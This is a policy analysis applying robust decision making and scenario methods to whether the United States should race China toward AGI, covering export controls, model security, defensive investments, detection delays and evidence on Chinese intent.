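The methods overlap. In *Supporting DMDU*, Kwakkel and Haasnoot break them down into common building blocks that analysts can combine to suit the problem. A study of the Colorado River basin, for example, used RDM to build an adaptive plan. The analysts worked out the best set of measures for each of many futures. The plan starts with the measures that appear in most of those sets and delays the others until it is clearer which future is coming.

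Triggers are hard to maintain. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms erode trust in a trigger and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Monitoring indicators also takes constant funding and skilled staff, without which it can decay into an occasional check. Even a good trigger works only if the people in office respect it. The climate study assumed that future legislatures would follow rules set by an earlier one, and didn't examine how to make them do so. A new president could abandon an AI plan, just as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

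### An RDM study of American AI policy

There doesn't appear to be a published RDM study of how fast the United States should develop AGI. In 2026, someone proposing a project of this kind on a forum wrote that they had not yet seen any computational exploratory modeling in AI governance, which means running a model under many assumptions without treating any of them as the forecast. However, the British Government Actuary's Department's *Shaping the future of uncertainty* (2026) names AI, along with climate change and demographic change, as an issue for which planners should consider how different futures might emerge instead of forecasting one.

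A study of the American choice could be set up as follows:

| Part of the study | What it could include |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | China's aim; the chance of detecting a race; how quickly followers copy a leading model; how much danger haste adds; whether a country that comes second can recover |
| Levers | Public funding; power plant permits; chip export rules; the share of research spent on safety; intelligence spending; the conditions for speeding up or slowing down |
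| Relationships | A year-by-year simulation of computing power, research, copying and safety knowledge in both countries |
| Measures | The chance of losing control of an AI system; the length of the American lead or lag; the chance of war; cost |

Chinese intent would be one of several uncertainties. In some futures Beijing would have a fixed aim, and in others it would follow a rule for reacting to what the United States does. The analysts wouldn't need to agree on how likely each future is before running the model.

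They would keep the four measures separate. The worked model added together the value of winning and the danger of racing, which implies an exchange rate between them. Officials with different fears would not agree on that rate, but they might all accept a minimum standard for each measure. For example, a policy might pass if it kept the chance of losing control below 5 percent and never left the United States more than a year behind. The tests might also show that in many futures no policy meets both standards, but officials would then at least know where they had to choose between the two.

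The tests would need little computing power. Testing 20 policies in 5,000 futures takes 100,000 runs, which one processor could finish in about 28 hours if each run took a second. Building the model would be much harder than running it. According to the forum proposal, large language models should reduce the programming costs, but think tanks that relied on the same one would overlook the same things.

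Planners may also want an AI system to do the reasoning. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, found little evidence that language models were competent at such tasks, but growing demand to use them anyway. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so his evidence about their skill is out of date. His point about deep uncertainty still applies, because even an excellent reasoner can't know a decision that China's leaders haven't made yet.

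Mengesha argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and include too little about how companies and governments would coordinate if prevention failed. He proposes that a public authority maintain a library of scenarios. AI laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for these scenarios, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, without needing a detailed simulation. Participants might also have to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met.

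Mengesha's scenarios are about AI accidents and misuse, but a government could apply the same idea to a Chinese race to AGI. For example, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon might both be planning to use the same chips, and it would be better to find that out before an emergency. But Washington would probably keep these plans secret, which would sacrifice some of the trust between participants that he wants the registry to create.

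The forum proposal points out that when every side keeps its intelligence highly classified, a signpost may be visible only when it is time to react. The government would then have to pay for preparations before it saw any sign, and most of those preparations would be for futures that never happened.

### Objections to the method

Critics can say that RDM uses probabilities implicitly, even though *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools* lists not needing them as one of RDM's proposed strengths. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds gives every future the same weight, and the analysts chose which futures to include. In the example above, coming second is a disaster in a third of the futures only because the table listed three values and one of them was −200. If the analysts had listed only −200, racing would have met the standard in 78 percent of futures and monitoring in 53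 percent. If they had left −200 out, the figures would have been 56 percent for racing and 96 percent for monitoring.

Whoever chooses the futures has power over the analysis. *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020), from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, raises this problem about scenarios that neither Ofgem nor any other body with a public service remit directly controlled. In a study of AI policy, the scenarios might come from a company that wants to sell chips or a commission that already favors racing.

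Defenders of RDM can reply that it makes these weights explicit at a later stage. In the example, racing meets the standard more often than monitoring only if the futures in which second place is a disaster carry more than about 62 percent of the weight. Officials can debate whether those futures deserve that much weight, which is much easier than agreeing on a probability for each of the 108 futures. This is a good reply, but it doesn't address futures that nobody included.

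A second difficulty is that the ranking depends on how analysts measure robustness, and each of the three policies comes first by at least one reasonable measure. With a regret limit of 10, monitoring did best in the example. With a limit of 5, Baseline does best, staying within it in 70 percent of futures, compared with 55 percent for monitoring and 48 percent for racing. Monitoring does best under minimax regret because its largest regret is 47, compared with 60 for each of the others. Racing does best under maximin because its worst outcome is −110, compared with −154 for monitoring and −170 for Baseline.

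RDM's practitioners accept that no measure of robustness is best in all circumstances, and they often treat the choice as part of framing the decision. This is sensible, since a strict limit and a loose one reflect different attitudes to loss. But it allows an official to try several measures and publish the one that supports the policy he already wanted. The parties could guard against this by agreeing on the measures before they see any results, then reporting the results for all of them.

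A robust policy can also be mediocre. Monitoring isn't the best policy in any of the 108 futures, because it always takes some resources. An official who is confident about China's aim might reasonably resent accepting a weaker policy because others are unsure. In the climate study, robustness meant giving up fairly little performance, and RDM can at least show officials how much they would give up.

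Regret can also make a policy look better than it is. In the worst of the 108 futures, China is racing, second place is a disaster and haste is very dangerous. A US policy of racing has zero regret there because it is the best of the three policies, but its payoff is −110. Judged by regret alone, it would count as a success. Analysts also need an absolute standard, and when every policy fails it, they should look for new policies instead of ranking the old ones.

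Robustness sometimes favors a bold policy over a cautious or middling one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by minimax regret across models with different structures, because experts disagree about which structure is correct. As the title indicates, accounting for this disagreement led to faster emissions cuts. A robust AI policy might similarly be bolder than the average expert recommendation, toward either speed or restraint.

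That study also suggests an answer to the most serious objection, that nobody has a trustworthy model of the AI race. RAND had this argument about its own combat simulations in 1982. Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, and a British fleet was about to begin a two-month voyage there. Skeptics at RAND challenged the modelers to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The modelers declined, saying their simulations were for insight rather than prediction, and the skeptics wondered how useful insight from an unreliable model could be.

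In RDM, a model can be useful without predicting anything if it helps people find the assumptions a plan depends on. Without knowing how the war would go, the British could still ask which ships they would miss most if it went badly. Analysts can also use several models. For the AI race, they could test each policy in Abraham and colleagues' game, in Tan's model of preemption, and in a version where a second racing country adds more danger. Monitoring and racing would both look worse in that last version, as the worked model showed, so a study that left it out would overstate how robust they are.

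This works less well for AGI than for the climate. The climate researchers could discard any future that didn't reproduce 50 years of recorded history. An AGI race has no such record, so analysts would have almost no basis for ruling out a strange model or an extreme assumption. They would have to keep a very wide range of futures, and might find that no policy does tolerably well in all of them.

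There is also little evidence on whether these methods lead to better decisions. RDM has had some laboratory and field tests, but its developers say it needs many more. *Evaluating deep uncertainty tools for complex decision problems* (2025) reports that nobody had systematically assessed how well such methods suit problems in which many uncertain conditions interact, and the choice between racing and restraint is one of those problems.

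## Which policies hold up whether or not China is racing

Officials have no trusted simulation of the AI race, so they have to reason through the possible futures. In a January 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who previously built AI systems in the government, describe eight possible worlds and suggest policies for each. China is racing to the frontier of AI in four of them and not in the other four, so comparing the policies for the two groups can show how much American policy should depend on Chinese intent.

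### Eight possible worlds

The eight worlds come from three questions with two possible answers each:

- *How far will AI progress?* It may reach superintelligence and begin to improve itself. Or it may stay "bounded and jagged", with excellent results in areas such as coding, poor judgment elsewhere, and limits that hold for at least a while.
- *How hard is it to catch up?* Rivals may be able to copy a breakthrough quickly, for example by stealing a model or training their own to imitate it. Or the breakthrough may depend on hardware, data and expertise that are much harder to reproduce.
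- *What is China doing?* It may be racing to the frontier, or putting its resources into using AI widely and copying American advances.

The true answers may lie in between. Sullivan and Feldman allow that China might take a middle path, which would make it more likely to follow closely behind the United States or even catch up.

Under the framework, officials choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether each proposed policy makes sense there. They then look for ways to prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even ones they consider unlikely. Finally, they hedge by working out which policies help in several worlds, which ones they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. The government would keep a plan ready for each world, and intelligence agencies would update the odds of each as evidence came in.

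Suppose officials choose a base case in which AI is bounded, catching up is hard and China isn't racing. They would concentrate on safety and let trustworthy American systems spread gradually. This approach would do the most harm if China was in fact racing to a superintelligence that nobody could copy, so officials might also guard the best American models and draft a plan for mobilization. They would be wary of publishing the weights of those models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Publication could be a good policy if copying is easy, but nobody can take weights back once others have downloaded them.

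This is quicker than robust decision making, in which analysts test policies before anyone says which future is likely. However, officials who disagree about China would choose different base cases and might argue about the forecast again. The essay also gives no rule for how much to spend on protection against an unlikely disaster.

The policies for each world and the proposals for an AGI strategy from RAND and CNAS are expert judgments, not simulation results. RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* calculated the regret and robustness of different policies across many simulated futures, but it covered economic growth and inequality, not a race with China.

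### Changing only China's aim

Officials can find out how much Chinese intent matters without choosing a base case, by comparing two worlds that differ only in China's aim and seeing which recommendations change. The table makes this comparison for all four pairs, using the essay's own recommendations.

| Worlds | If China is racing | If China isn't racing | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
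| 1 and 2: superintelligence, hard to catch up | Consider a Manhattan Project; tighten export controls to the limit of what is enforceable; explore a restraint agreement with China | Avoid emergency mobilization; slow down alone if safety needs time; give allies selective access | High research spending; protection of models and computing power |
| 3 and 4: superintelligence, easy to catch up | Race "defensively", adding new security with each advance | Consider holding back, though China might race secretly; compete in robotics and in spreading AI abroad | Stronger defenses; work against loss of control and uncontrolled spread |
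| 5 and 6: bounded AI, hard to catch up | Pursue long-term industrial policy; spread American systems abroad early | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity; spread systems more slowly and selectively | Partnerships built on American AI |
| 7 and 8: bounded AI, easy to catch up | Innovate at least as fast as China; make AI exports central to foreign policy | Let expected revenue guide investment, with less public money | A contest to spread AI abroad; a large role for open models |

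In every pair, China's aim affects the pace and public funding of frontier development. It makes much less difference to what the United States should protect. In the last pair, it hardly changes the main task of getting American systems into use around the world.

How easily others can catch up can matter as much as whether China is racing. China is racing toward superintelligence in both World 1 and World 3. A single, secretive national project might make sense in World 1, but Sullivan and Feldman think it would add little security in World 3 because others would quickly copy whatever it built. Washington may also find it easier to measure how quickly Chinese developers match American advances than to learn what Chinese leaders want.

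A weakness of the pairs is that they change China's aim while holding everything else fixed. China would probably start racing if it saw superintelligence coming, so World 2 could turn into World 1 just when the stakes were highest. Any policy designed for World 2 therefore needs to be one that can be changed quickly.

The matrix also omits whether people could control a superintelligence. If superintelligence came within reach, Sullivan and Feldman would replace the question of how far AI will progress with whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous. The answer could matter more than anything about China in deciding how fast to go. In the worked model, a larger danger was enough to shift the choice from racing to restraint.

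### No-regret, low-regret and uncontroversial

A no-regret move is beneficial in every future considered, while a low-regret move is slightly harmful in at least one. An uncontroversial move has few opponents, perhaps because nobody has noticed its drawbacks.

Suppose a measure costs 3 and is worth 10 if China is racing. If it is worth 4 when China isn't racing, it is a no-regret move. If it is worth only 2 in that case, it loses 1, which makes it a low-regret move. The number of politicians who support the measure doesn't affect either classification.

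A first round of spending on a measure may be worth its cost in every scenario, while a fifth may not be worth it in any. Officials may also have to choose between no-regret measures that need the same engineers or budget.

Lists of such policies vary greatly in length. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* covers areas including transparency, resilience and diplomacy, and includes extending the American lead over China to buy time for managing risks. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh considers near-term AI policy confusing, with only two recommendations as exceptions. He warns that some proposals look great until someone traces their effects through a scenario.

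RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies and ends with several "no-regret steps" that could be the first foundations of a comprehensive strategy. A summary written by ChatGPT, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era* (Pascal's Chatbot Q&As), lists the six strategies' goals as leading in AI technology, spreading AI through the American economy, making the United States the hub of global AI networks, ensuring safety at home, sharing the benefits with Americans, and sharing them with the wider world.

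These strategies differ in what the country wants, while the facts it faces vary across the eight worlds. A step that served all six goals would therefore survive a change of president but could still fail if the government had misjudged China. Such steps are only foundations, so the government would still have to decide how fast to build AGI.

### A Manhattan-style project

A Manhattan Project for AGI is far from a no-regret move. Sullivan and Feldman suggest considering one only in World 1, which requires three conditions. If each condition independently had a 70 percent chance of holding, there would be a 34 percent chance that all three held. The conditions are probably linked, since progress toward superintelligence would encourage China to race, so the chance of all three could be higher.

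The project would be very expensive, and it would be hard to reverse after companies had reorganized around it. The government would also have to choose between one secure organization and several competing laboratories, which might get results faster.

A secret American crash program could also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI. Such a program would be an obvious target. But Karl Mueller points out in Kreps and colleagues that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, believing that China would be better at using it. Sabotage would then delay research they hoped to steal, so the program would be safer from attack, but it would largely be producing secrets for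 China to take.

Drafting a plan for such a project is a much better bet than starting one. The plan would take some staff time and could save months if China turned out to be racing.

### Export controls

The case for export controls depends on what China is aiming for and how easy it is to catch up. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten them as far as possible. In World 3, where catching up is easy, controls on American chips would be almost useless if China had good chips of its own, but they could still delay China if it relied on stolen models or copied techniques. In World 5, controls would help slow China down, as long as they didn't get in the way of American sales elsewhere. In World 7, they would help less and might even hurt the United States in the contest to spread AI abroad.

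If China isn't racing, export controls have no Chinese AGI project to slow. They might still limit how much ordinary AI Chinese companies could run at home or sell abroad, but the United States would have to weigh that commercial benefit against its own lost sales.

Controls may also become less effective over time. *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market*, from NYU's Development Research Institute, describes them as having a "half-life". When controls are broad or confusing, competitors develop substitutes faster, partner countries look for other suppliers, and American companies lose sales that pay for research.

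An invented example shows how much it could matter if export controls spur China to develop its own chips sooner. Suppose China would otherwise have good chips of its own in ten years, and until then American companies could earn 4 units a year by selling to it. Keeping chips from China is worth 10 units a year if it is racing and 2 if it isn't. If the controls lead China to develop its own chips in five years, the benefit stops then, but the United States still loses ten years of sales.

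| How long the controls work | Net result if China is racing | Net result if China isn't racing | Chance of racing at which controls break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | +60 | −20 | 25% |
| Five years | +10 | −30 | 75% |

An official who thought there was a 50 percent chance that China was racing would therefore support the controls if they lasted ten years and oppose them if they lasted five. But if AGI arrived within five years, the break-even chance would return to 25 percent, because the later losses would come too late to matter. Much of the disagreement about chips may come from disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

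Export controls are only partly reversible, because Washington can issue licenses at any time but can't undo a Chinese chip industry that grew in response to the controls. China could also retaliate where the United States is weaker. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the American focus on chips, frontier models and cloud computing favors areas where the country is strong. A broader view would include raw materials, components and energy, as well as the networks and devices through which people use AI.

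Export controls therefore don't hold up in every scenario. Narrow controls on the most advanced chips may be a low-regret policy, because they put fewer sales at risk and give other countries less reason to look for other suppliers. Broad controls are a bet that China is racing, that it can't soon replace what it loses access to, or that AGI is close.

### Protecting models

The case for stopping the theft of model weights depends much less on whether China is racing. China would want American models to save time if it were racing, and would need them even more if it preferred to follow. Mueller expects espionage to be a priority under a fast-following strategy.

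Security measures such as guards, background checks and restricted computers slow developers down, and the delay hurts more if coming first is very valuable. These measures may also do little in worlds where copying is easy, because a rival can train its model on another model's answers or hire people who know how it was made, without obtaining the weights. Sullivan and Feldman think that in World 7 secrecy would achieve little and the better policy may be to publish or widely license safe versions of key systems.

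Securing a model is a low-regret move even in worlds where it isn't clearly worthwhile, because the developer keeps the option of publishing the model later, whereas a theft can't be undone. It is also unlikely to alarm China much, since locking up a model threatens nobody.

### Cyber and biological defense

Defenses against cyberattacks and engineered diseases come closest to no-regret moves. They are the main task in World 3, where everyone can soon copy a superintelligence. They are also useful if AI progress is limited, because people could still misuse existing systems.

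Making vaccines faster and preparing power companies to survive AI-assisted attacks would be useful whether or not China is racing, because the threats they address don't depend on who wins the race. In Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon predicts that AGI's most worrying effects on security will come from laboratory accidents and from individuals and small groups that gain access to weapons of mass destruction. Both measures would also help without AGI, since faster vaccine production is useful in a natural pandemic and the power companies would be able to survive ordinary attacks too.

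Some of these measures can start before Washington chooses a pace for AGI. Individuals, companies, and state and local governments can contribute, according to RAND work on building advantage through resilience, which draws on earlier experience with civil defense and preparation for terrorism.

But some defensive work could alarm a rival. Secret research on dangerous germs might look like a weapons program, whereas stockpiling masks would not. Fearon thinks the United States and China may share an interest in keeping biological weapons from spreading, but he warns that the research behind them can also have enormous benefits and that prohibited work is hard to monitor.

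The first improvements to weak hospital networks and disease surveillance are probably no-regret moves, but an unlimited defense budget isn't one. No amount of spending would cover every threat, and the more the government buys, the harder it becomes to show that the next purchase would be worthwhile if AI stalls.

### Spreading American AI abroad

Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) argues for exporting AI on grounds that don't depend on China racing to AGI. American companies would gain customers in large, growing markets and could spend the revenue on research. Other countries would get help with health care, education and agriculture, and if they used American technical standards, Washington would gain influence over their rules. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* goes further, describing the competition as a marathon to spread AI instead of a sprint to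 AGI.

Diffusion, the spread and adoption of AI, is useful in all eight worlds, but the kind of diffusion needed varies. If AI were bounded and China were racing, Sullivan and Feldman would spread American systems quickly, before Chinese ones took hold. If China weren't racing and catching up were hard, they would be more selective and put safety ahead of speed. In World 2, where the United States might be the only country with superintelligence, they would give allies secure access while preventing uncontrolled spread.

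A program to sell as much AI as possible is therefore not a no-regret move, even though some exports are worthwhile in every scenario. It costs public money if the government finances data centers in places that private companies avoid. It could also make theft easier by putting valuable chips and models in more places, and NYU DRI notes that diffusion and security conflict. The program would fail most seriously if the systems became dangerous after other countries depended on them.

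Ordinary applications are safer to export than the best models. A hospital abroad can use a good diagnostic system without anyone there having access to the best models, and the United States can offer more later if China starts to race.

### Energy, talent and basic research

Sullivan and Feldman expect energy, talent and basic research to matter in most AI futures. Investing in them would help the US race without committing it to racing, and much of the value would remain if AI progress slowed.

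Investments in AI infrastructure aren't all equally safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a power plant costs 100 and is worth 150 if AI demand booms. Without a boom, it is still worth 95 because it can sell electricity to homes and factories. A data center full of AI chips also costs 100 and is worth 200 in a boom, but only 30 without one, because the chips soon become outdated. The power plant is a low-regret investment because it could lose only 5, while the data center could lose 70 and pays off only if AI demand booms.

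Basic research has a different weakness, which is that rivals can use published results, and a country that is good at copying may benefit as much as the one that paid for the research. But the United States still gains from the research, and some of it will be useful outside AI. Research into new approaches to AI also hedges against current methods stalling.

Attracting talented immigrants may be worthwhile in all eight worlds, and it denies rivals some of that talent. But it is politically contentious, so officials who look only for uncontroversial measures could miss it. They might instead approve a popular subsidy for data centers without asking what would happen if demand fell.

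China might be uneasy about a rapid expansion of American electricity and computing capacity, since some of it would look the same whether the United States was building a reserve or starting a race. The US government could lower this risk by investing first in things with obvious uses outside AI, such as transmission lines and university research.

### Resilience before winning or slowing

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and on keeping as many long-term options as possible. They do not intend the strategy as a way to win the race or to restrict progress.

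The Rideout strategy draws on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can survive a first strike and retaliate has less reason to strike first in a panic, and its rival has less to gain from attacking. The strategy would make American AI laboratories and infrastructure harder to disrupt and would develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists ways to protect AI from attack: intercepting attackers, hiding targets, hardening them, and keeping backups so that no single loss is fatal. He describes these measures as mostly unconditional, because the United States takes them in advance instead of promising to act if China does something. They can therefore help whether or not China is racing. But most of the cost also comes in advance, and because attackers can choose the weakest point, a defense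 with a few gaps may provide little protection.

Resilience could also weaken the case for racing. In the illustrative version of the RAND game with an added danger of 10, racing beat Baseline by 12 against a racing China and by 2 against an ordinary competitor. Suppose resilience raises the value of second place from 40 to 70. The gain from speed then falls from 12 to 6, so racing is better than Baseline by 6 against a racing China but worse by 4 against an ordinary competitor. Against a China that isn't seeking AGI, racing is still worse by 10. Racing's largest regret therefore stays at 10 while Baseline's falls from 12 to 6, so the minimax regret choice would switch from racing to Baseline. Resilience costs the same under either policy, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison.

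This example assumes that resilience makes second place much less harmful, which might not be true. An unsigned critique, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), objects that nuclear weapons don't improve themselves, while AGI might. If the leader's abilities grew fast enough, a country could ride out the transition and still matter little afterward. Rideout probably fails most badly in this future. Nuclear weapons might still protect such a country from invasion, as Fearon argues, but they wouldn't restore its economy or influence.

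The critique also disputes that Rideout would be relatively cheap. Backup sites, new agencies and stronger defenses would take money and engineers, and might slow American AI companies during a close race. Beijing could also mistake stronger defenses at American laboratories for preparation for a confrontation. Given these drawbacks, Rideout is better described as low-regret, and only for protections whose drawbacks are modest compared with the losses they prevent.

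Rideout also leaves the pace of development undecided. A government that hardens its laboratories could still either race or slow down. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance instead of threatening preventive war. Mutual restraint, unlike resilience, needs China's cooperation.

An AI agreement with China also needs ways to check that both sides are keeping their word. In Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage notes that past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, and he recommends starting early on AI. One idea he describes is to account for how a country uses most of its computing power, so that the unexplained remainder is too small to matter. Research on such tools is a real option in the strict sense because it costs relatively little, and without it Washington might have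 to refuse a good agreement that nobody could verify.

### Preparing for a crisis

Officials can also prepare for crises without predicting which one will happen. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall how the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the plans of three presidents. Officials could foresee many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt whether they expect a lot from AI or very little.

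A government can write a plan for a disaster without choosing its everyday policy as though the disaster were certain, just as a city can train for an earthquake without evacuating everyone today. So the essay doesn't argue for maximin, despite its title.

RAND has tested some of these crises in exercises led by a simulated national security adviser. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each scenario is both an acute crisis and a signpost toward a future transformed by AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in another exercise in the series prioritized analyzing AI and cyber incidents quickly, making critical infrastructure more resilient, and having a detailed plan before the crisis began.

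Such exercises show which measures participants would want in a fictional crisis. They can also reveal missing powers or equipment at little cost, but they can't show whether the measures would work. They are less useful if officials become attached to one scenario or forget the plan afterwards.

### Testing CNAS's recommendations

CNAS makes nine recommendations to American policymakers. It doesn't claim that they are no-regret moves, and its analysis assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, so they aren't tailored to a world in which AI stalls. CNAS did not make the assessments in the last two columns below.

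| Recommendation | If China isn't seeking AGI | Main cost or way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Balance near-term and long-term AI bets | Still useful | May spend too little on whichever bet proves decisive |
| Keep American resources and technology from aiding China's AI | Less valuable | Loses sales and encourages substitutes |
| Open diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China | Useful for accidents and misuse | Talks may produce nothing |
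| Track inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems | Useful for finding this out | Secret or gradual progress may escape notice |
| Test in an exercise when and how to stop China from developing AGI | Little use | Could alarm China if it leaked |
| Prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first | Little use | Fails if the leader can't be caught |
| Limit and counter authoritarian digital infrastructure | Still useful | May antagonize countries that already use it |
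| Offer AI that is compatible with democracy, without unnecessary limits on other countries' choices | Still useful | Costs money and may spread risky systems |
| Build programs to cushion AGI's effects on society | Still useful | Expensive if the disruption is small |

Diplomatic channels and social programs are valuable for reasons that have little to do with a race. Even if China isn't seeking AGI, it could have an AI accident that affects the United States, and American workers could lose their jobs to American AI. A large social program would cost much more than a diplomatic channel, but the government could design the program now and wait for signs of disruption before paying for most of it.

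The exercise on stopping China's AGI is cheap, but if its results leaked, Beijing might mistake a contingency study for a decision to act. Preparing to copy Chinese AGI is a hedge that is most valuable if China is ahead and the United States can catch up. Some of the same skills would help the United States understand Chinese models in the meantime.

Many of the other recommendations depend on tracking, which the government would use to decide when to tighten controls, enlarge a social program or activate a mobilization plan. A tracking system that worked would be worth a modest cost in almost any future. But a government that trusted a faulty system could be worse off than one that knew it lacked reliable information.

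## Could the United States tell in time that China is racing?

Tracking China's progress toward AGI is worth the cost only if a race would produce visible signs that differ from those of ordinary AI development and appear early enough to act on. Satellite pictures can reveal a new data center fairly early, but China would also build data centers for ordinary uses such as shopping apps. A defector's account of a secret AGI program might be conclusive but arrive two years too late.

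### How early is early enough

Let *D* be the detection delay, the number of months between the start of a Chinese race and the day the US government is convinced of it. Let *R* be the number of months before an American response takes effect, and *L* the number of months, counted from the start of the race, until China has a lead that the United States can't recover. Monitoring works only if

*D* + *R* < *L*

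Suppose that *D* is 8 months, *R* is 9 and *L* is 24. The response takes effect in month 17, with seven months to spare. If officials then spend another eight months arguing about whether the evidence is real, the response comes a month too late. *D* therefore includes both the time analysts take to find evidence and the time a president takes to believe them.

Nobody knows these numbers in advance. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 20 percent chance the United States never notices the race, and that otherwise *D* is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 16 months.

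| Months until China's lead is decisive (*L*) | Months to respond (*R*) | Chance of responding in time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9 | 73% |
| 18 | 9 | 33% |
| 18 | 5 | 60% |

In the worked model with an added danger of 30, monitoring never has the highest expected value when the chance of detection is below about 38 percent. Here, a deadline six months earlier would push the chance below that level, and a response four months faster would bring it back up. Responding a month sooner helps exactly as much as detecting a month sooner, so spare chips and a drafted mobilization order can make up for mediocre intelligence.

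*L* is the hardest of the three to estimate. It would be short if AI took over AI research and the leader pulled away, and longer if the United States started well ahead. If the country in second place could always recover, there would be no deadline, and slow detection would be harmful but not disastrous.

### Telling a race from ordinary progress

Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that China is racing. They then see a surge in chip orders, which they would expect 80 percent of the time if China were racing and 40 percent of the time if it weren't. Their estimate should rise only to 33 percent. If they learn instead that several leading researchers have disappeared into a military laboratory, which they would expect 30 percent of the time if China were racing and 2 percent of the time if it weren't, their estimate should rise to 79 percent.

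If chip orders don't surge, the chance of a race falls from 20 to 8 percent. If no researchers disappear, it falls only to 15 percent, because most races wouldn't produce that sign. A government that watched only for dramatic signs like disappearances would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would learn little from a year without them.

### What China seems to be aiming at

A CNAS study by Jacob Stokes considered four interpretations of Chinese policy and concluded in August 2026 that a messy, still-developing mix of all four might fit best. According to *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (Il Quotidiano del Sud, 2026), an Italian article about the study, Stokes finds that AGI is not currently a formally defined national goal in China. However, the country's fifteenth Five-Year Plan mentions exploring paths toward AGI, and some Chinese companies and institutions describe it as a long-term prospect.

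Spending is some of the best evidence that China isn't racing. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI capital projects in 2025. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, estimates that China spends $50 billion to $80 billion a year on AI and the United States more than $1 trillion. He thinks few, if any, Chinese labs share Silicon Valley's view that AGI is worth betting everything on.

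Chinese leaders also talk mostly about applications. Xi Jinping called for deep integration of AI with industry at a 2025 Politburo session, according to the official account quoted in AEI's *China's AI Strategy*. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described Chinese officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* identifies competitions in efficiency, adoption and physical products such as robots, cars and phones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that there were no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

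Some of this evidence may reflect China's constraints rather than its goals. Brookings attributes the Chinese approach partly to necessity, because American export controls and smaller budgets make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to compete on computing power. With plenty of chips, China might behave differently. But after Washington relaxed its export controls, Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to favor Chinese chipmakers. A government that hoped to reach AGI within two years would probably have taken the chips, though one preparing for a ten-year race might not have.

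The opposing case starts from the idea that China can pursue AGI and applications together. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the Party sees frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as reinforcing each other. If so, heavy spending on factory robots is not evidence against an AGI program. Jamestown traces the interest in breakthroughs to a 2018 Politburo session and cites later AGI initiatives in Beijing and several provinces, starting in 2020, and AGI-linked targets in the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025. *China's Embodied AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an expert assessment of Chinese scientific papers that supports China's public claim to be working toward AGI.

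Chinese company leaders are often more direct than officials. The China analyst Kyle Chan finds in his newsletter, High Capacity, that many of them talk openly and frequently about pursuing AGI. By November 2026, some were also discussing AI that improves itself. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing is driven mainly by fear of falling further behind the United States and believes it can close the gap.

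The documents are weaker evidence than they look. Jamestown finds AGI-linked targets in the AI+ plan, while Graylin describes the same plan as an effort to get nearly every company to adopt AI. Translation is part of the problem. High Capacity notes that the Chinese term for AGI can sound more like "general AI", and that a set of Beijing city measures on AGI hardly differs from discussions of regular AI. Some local AGI initiatives may therefore have little to do with AGI in the American sense. The scientific papers are stronger evidence that Chinese researchers are working toward AGI, but they don't show that the state is racing to build it.

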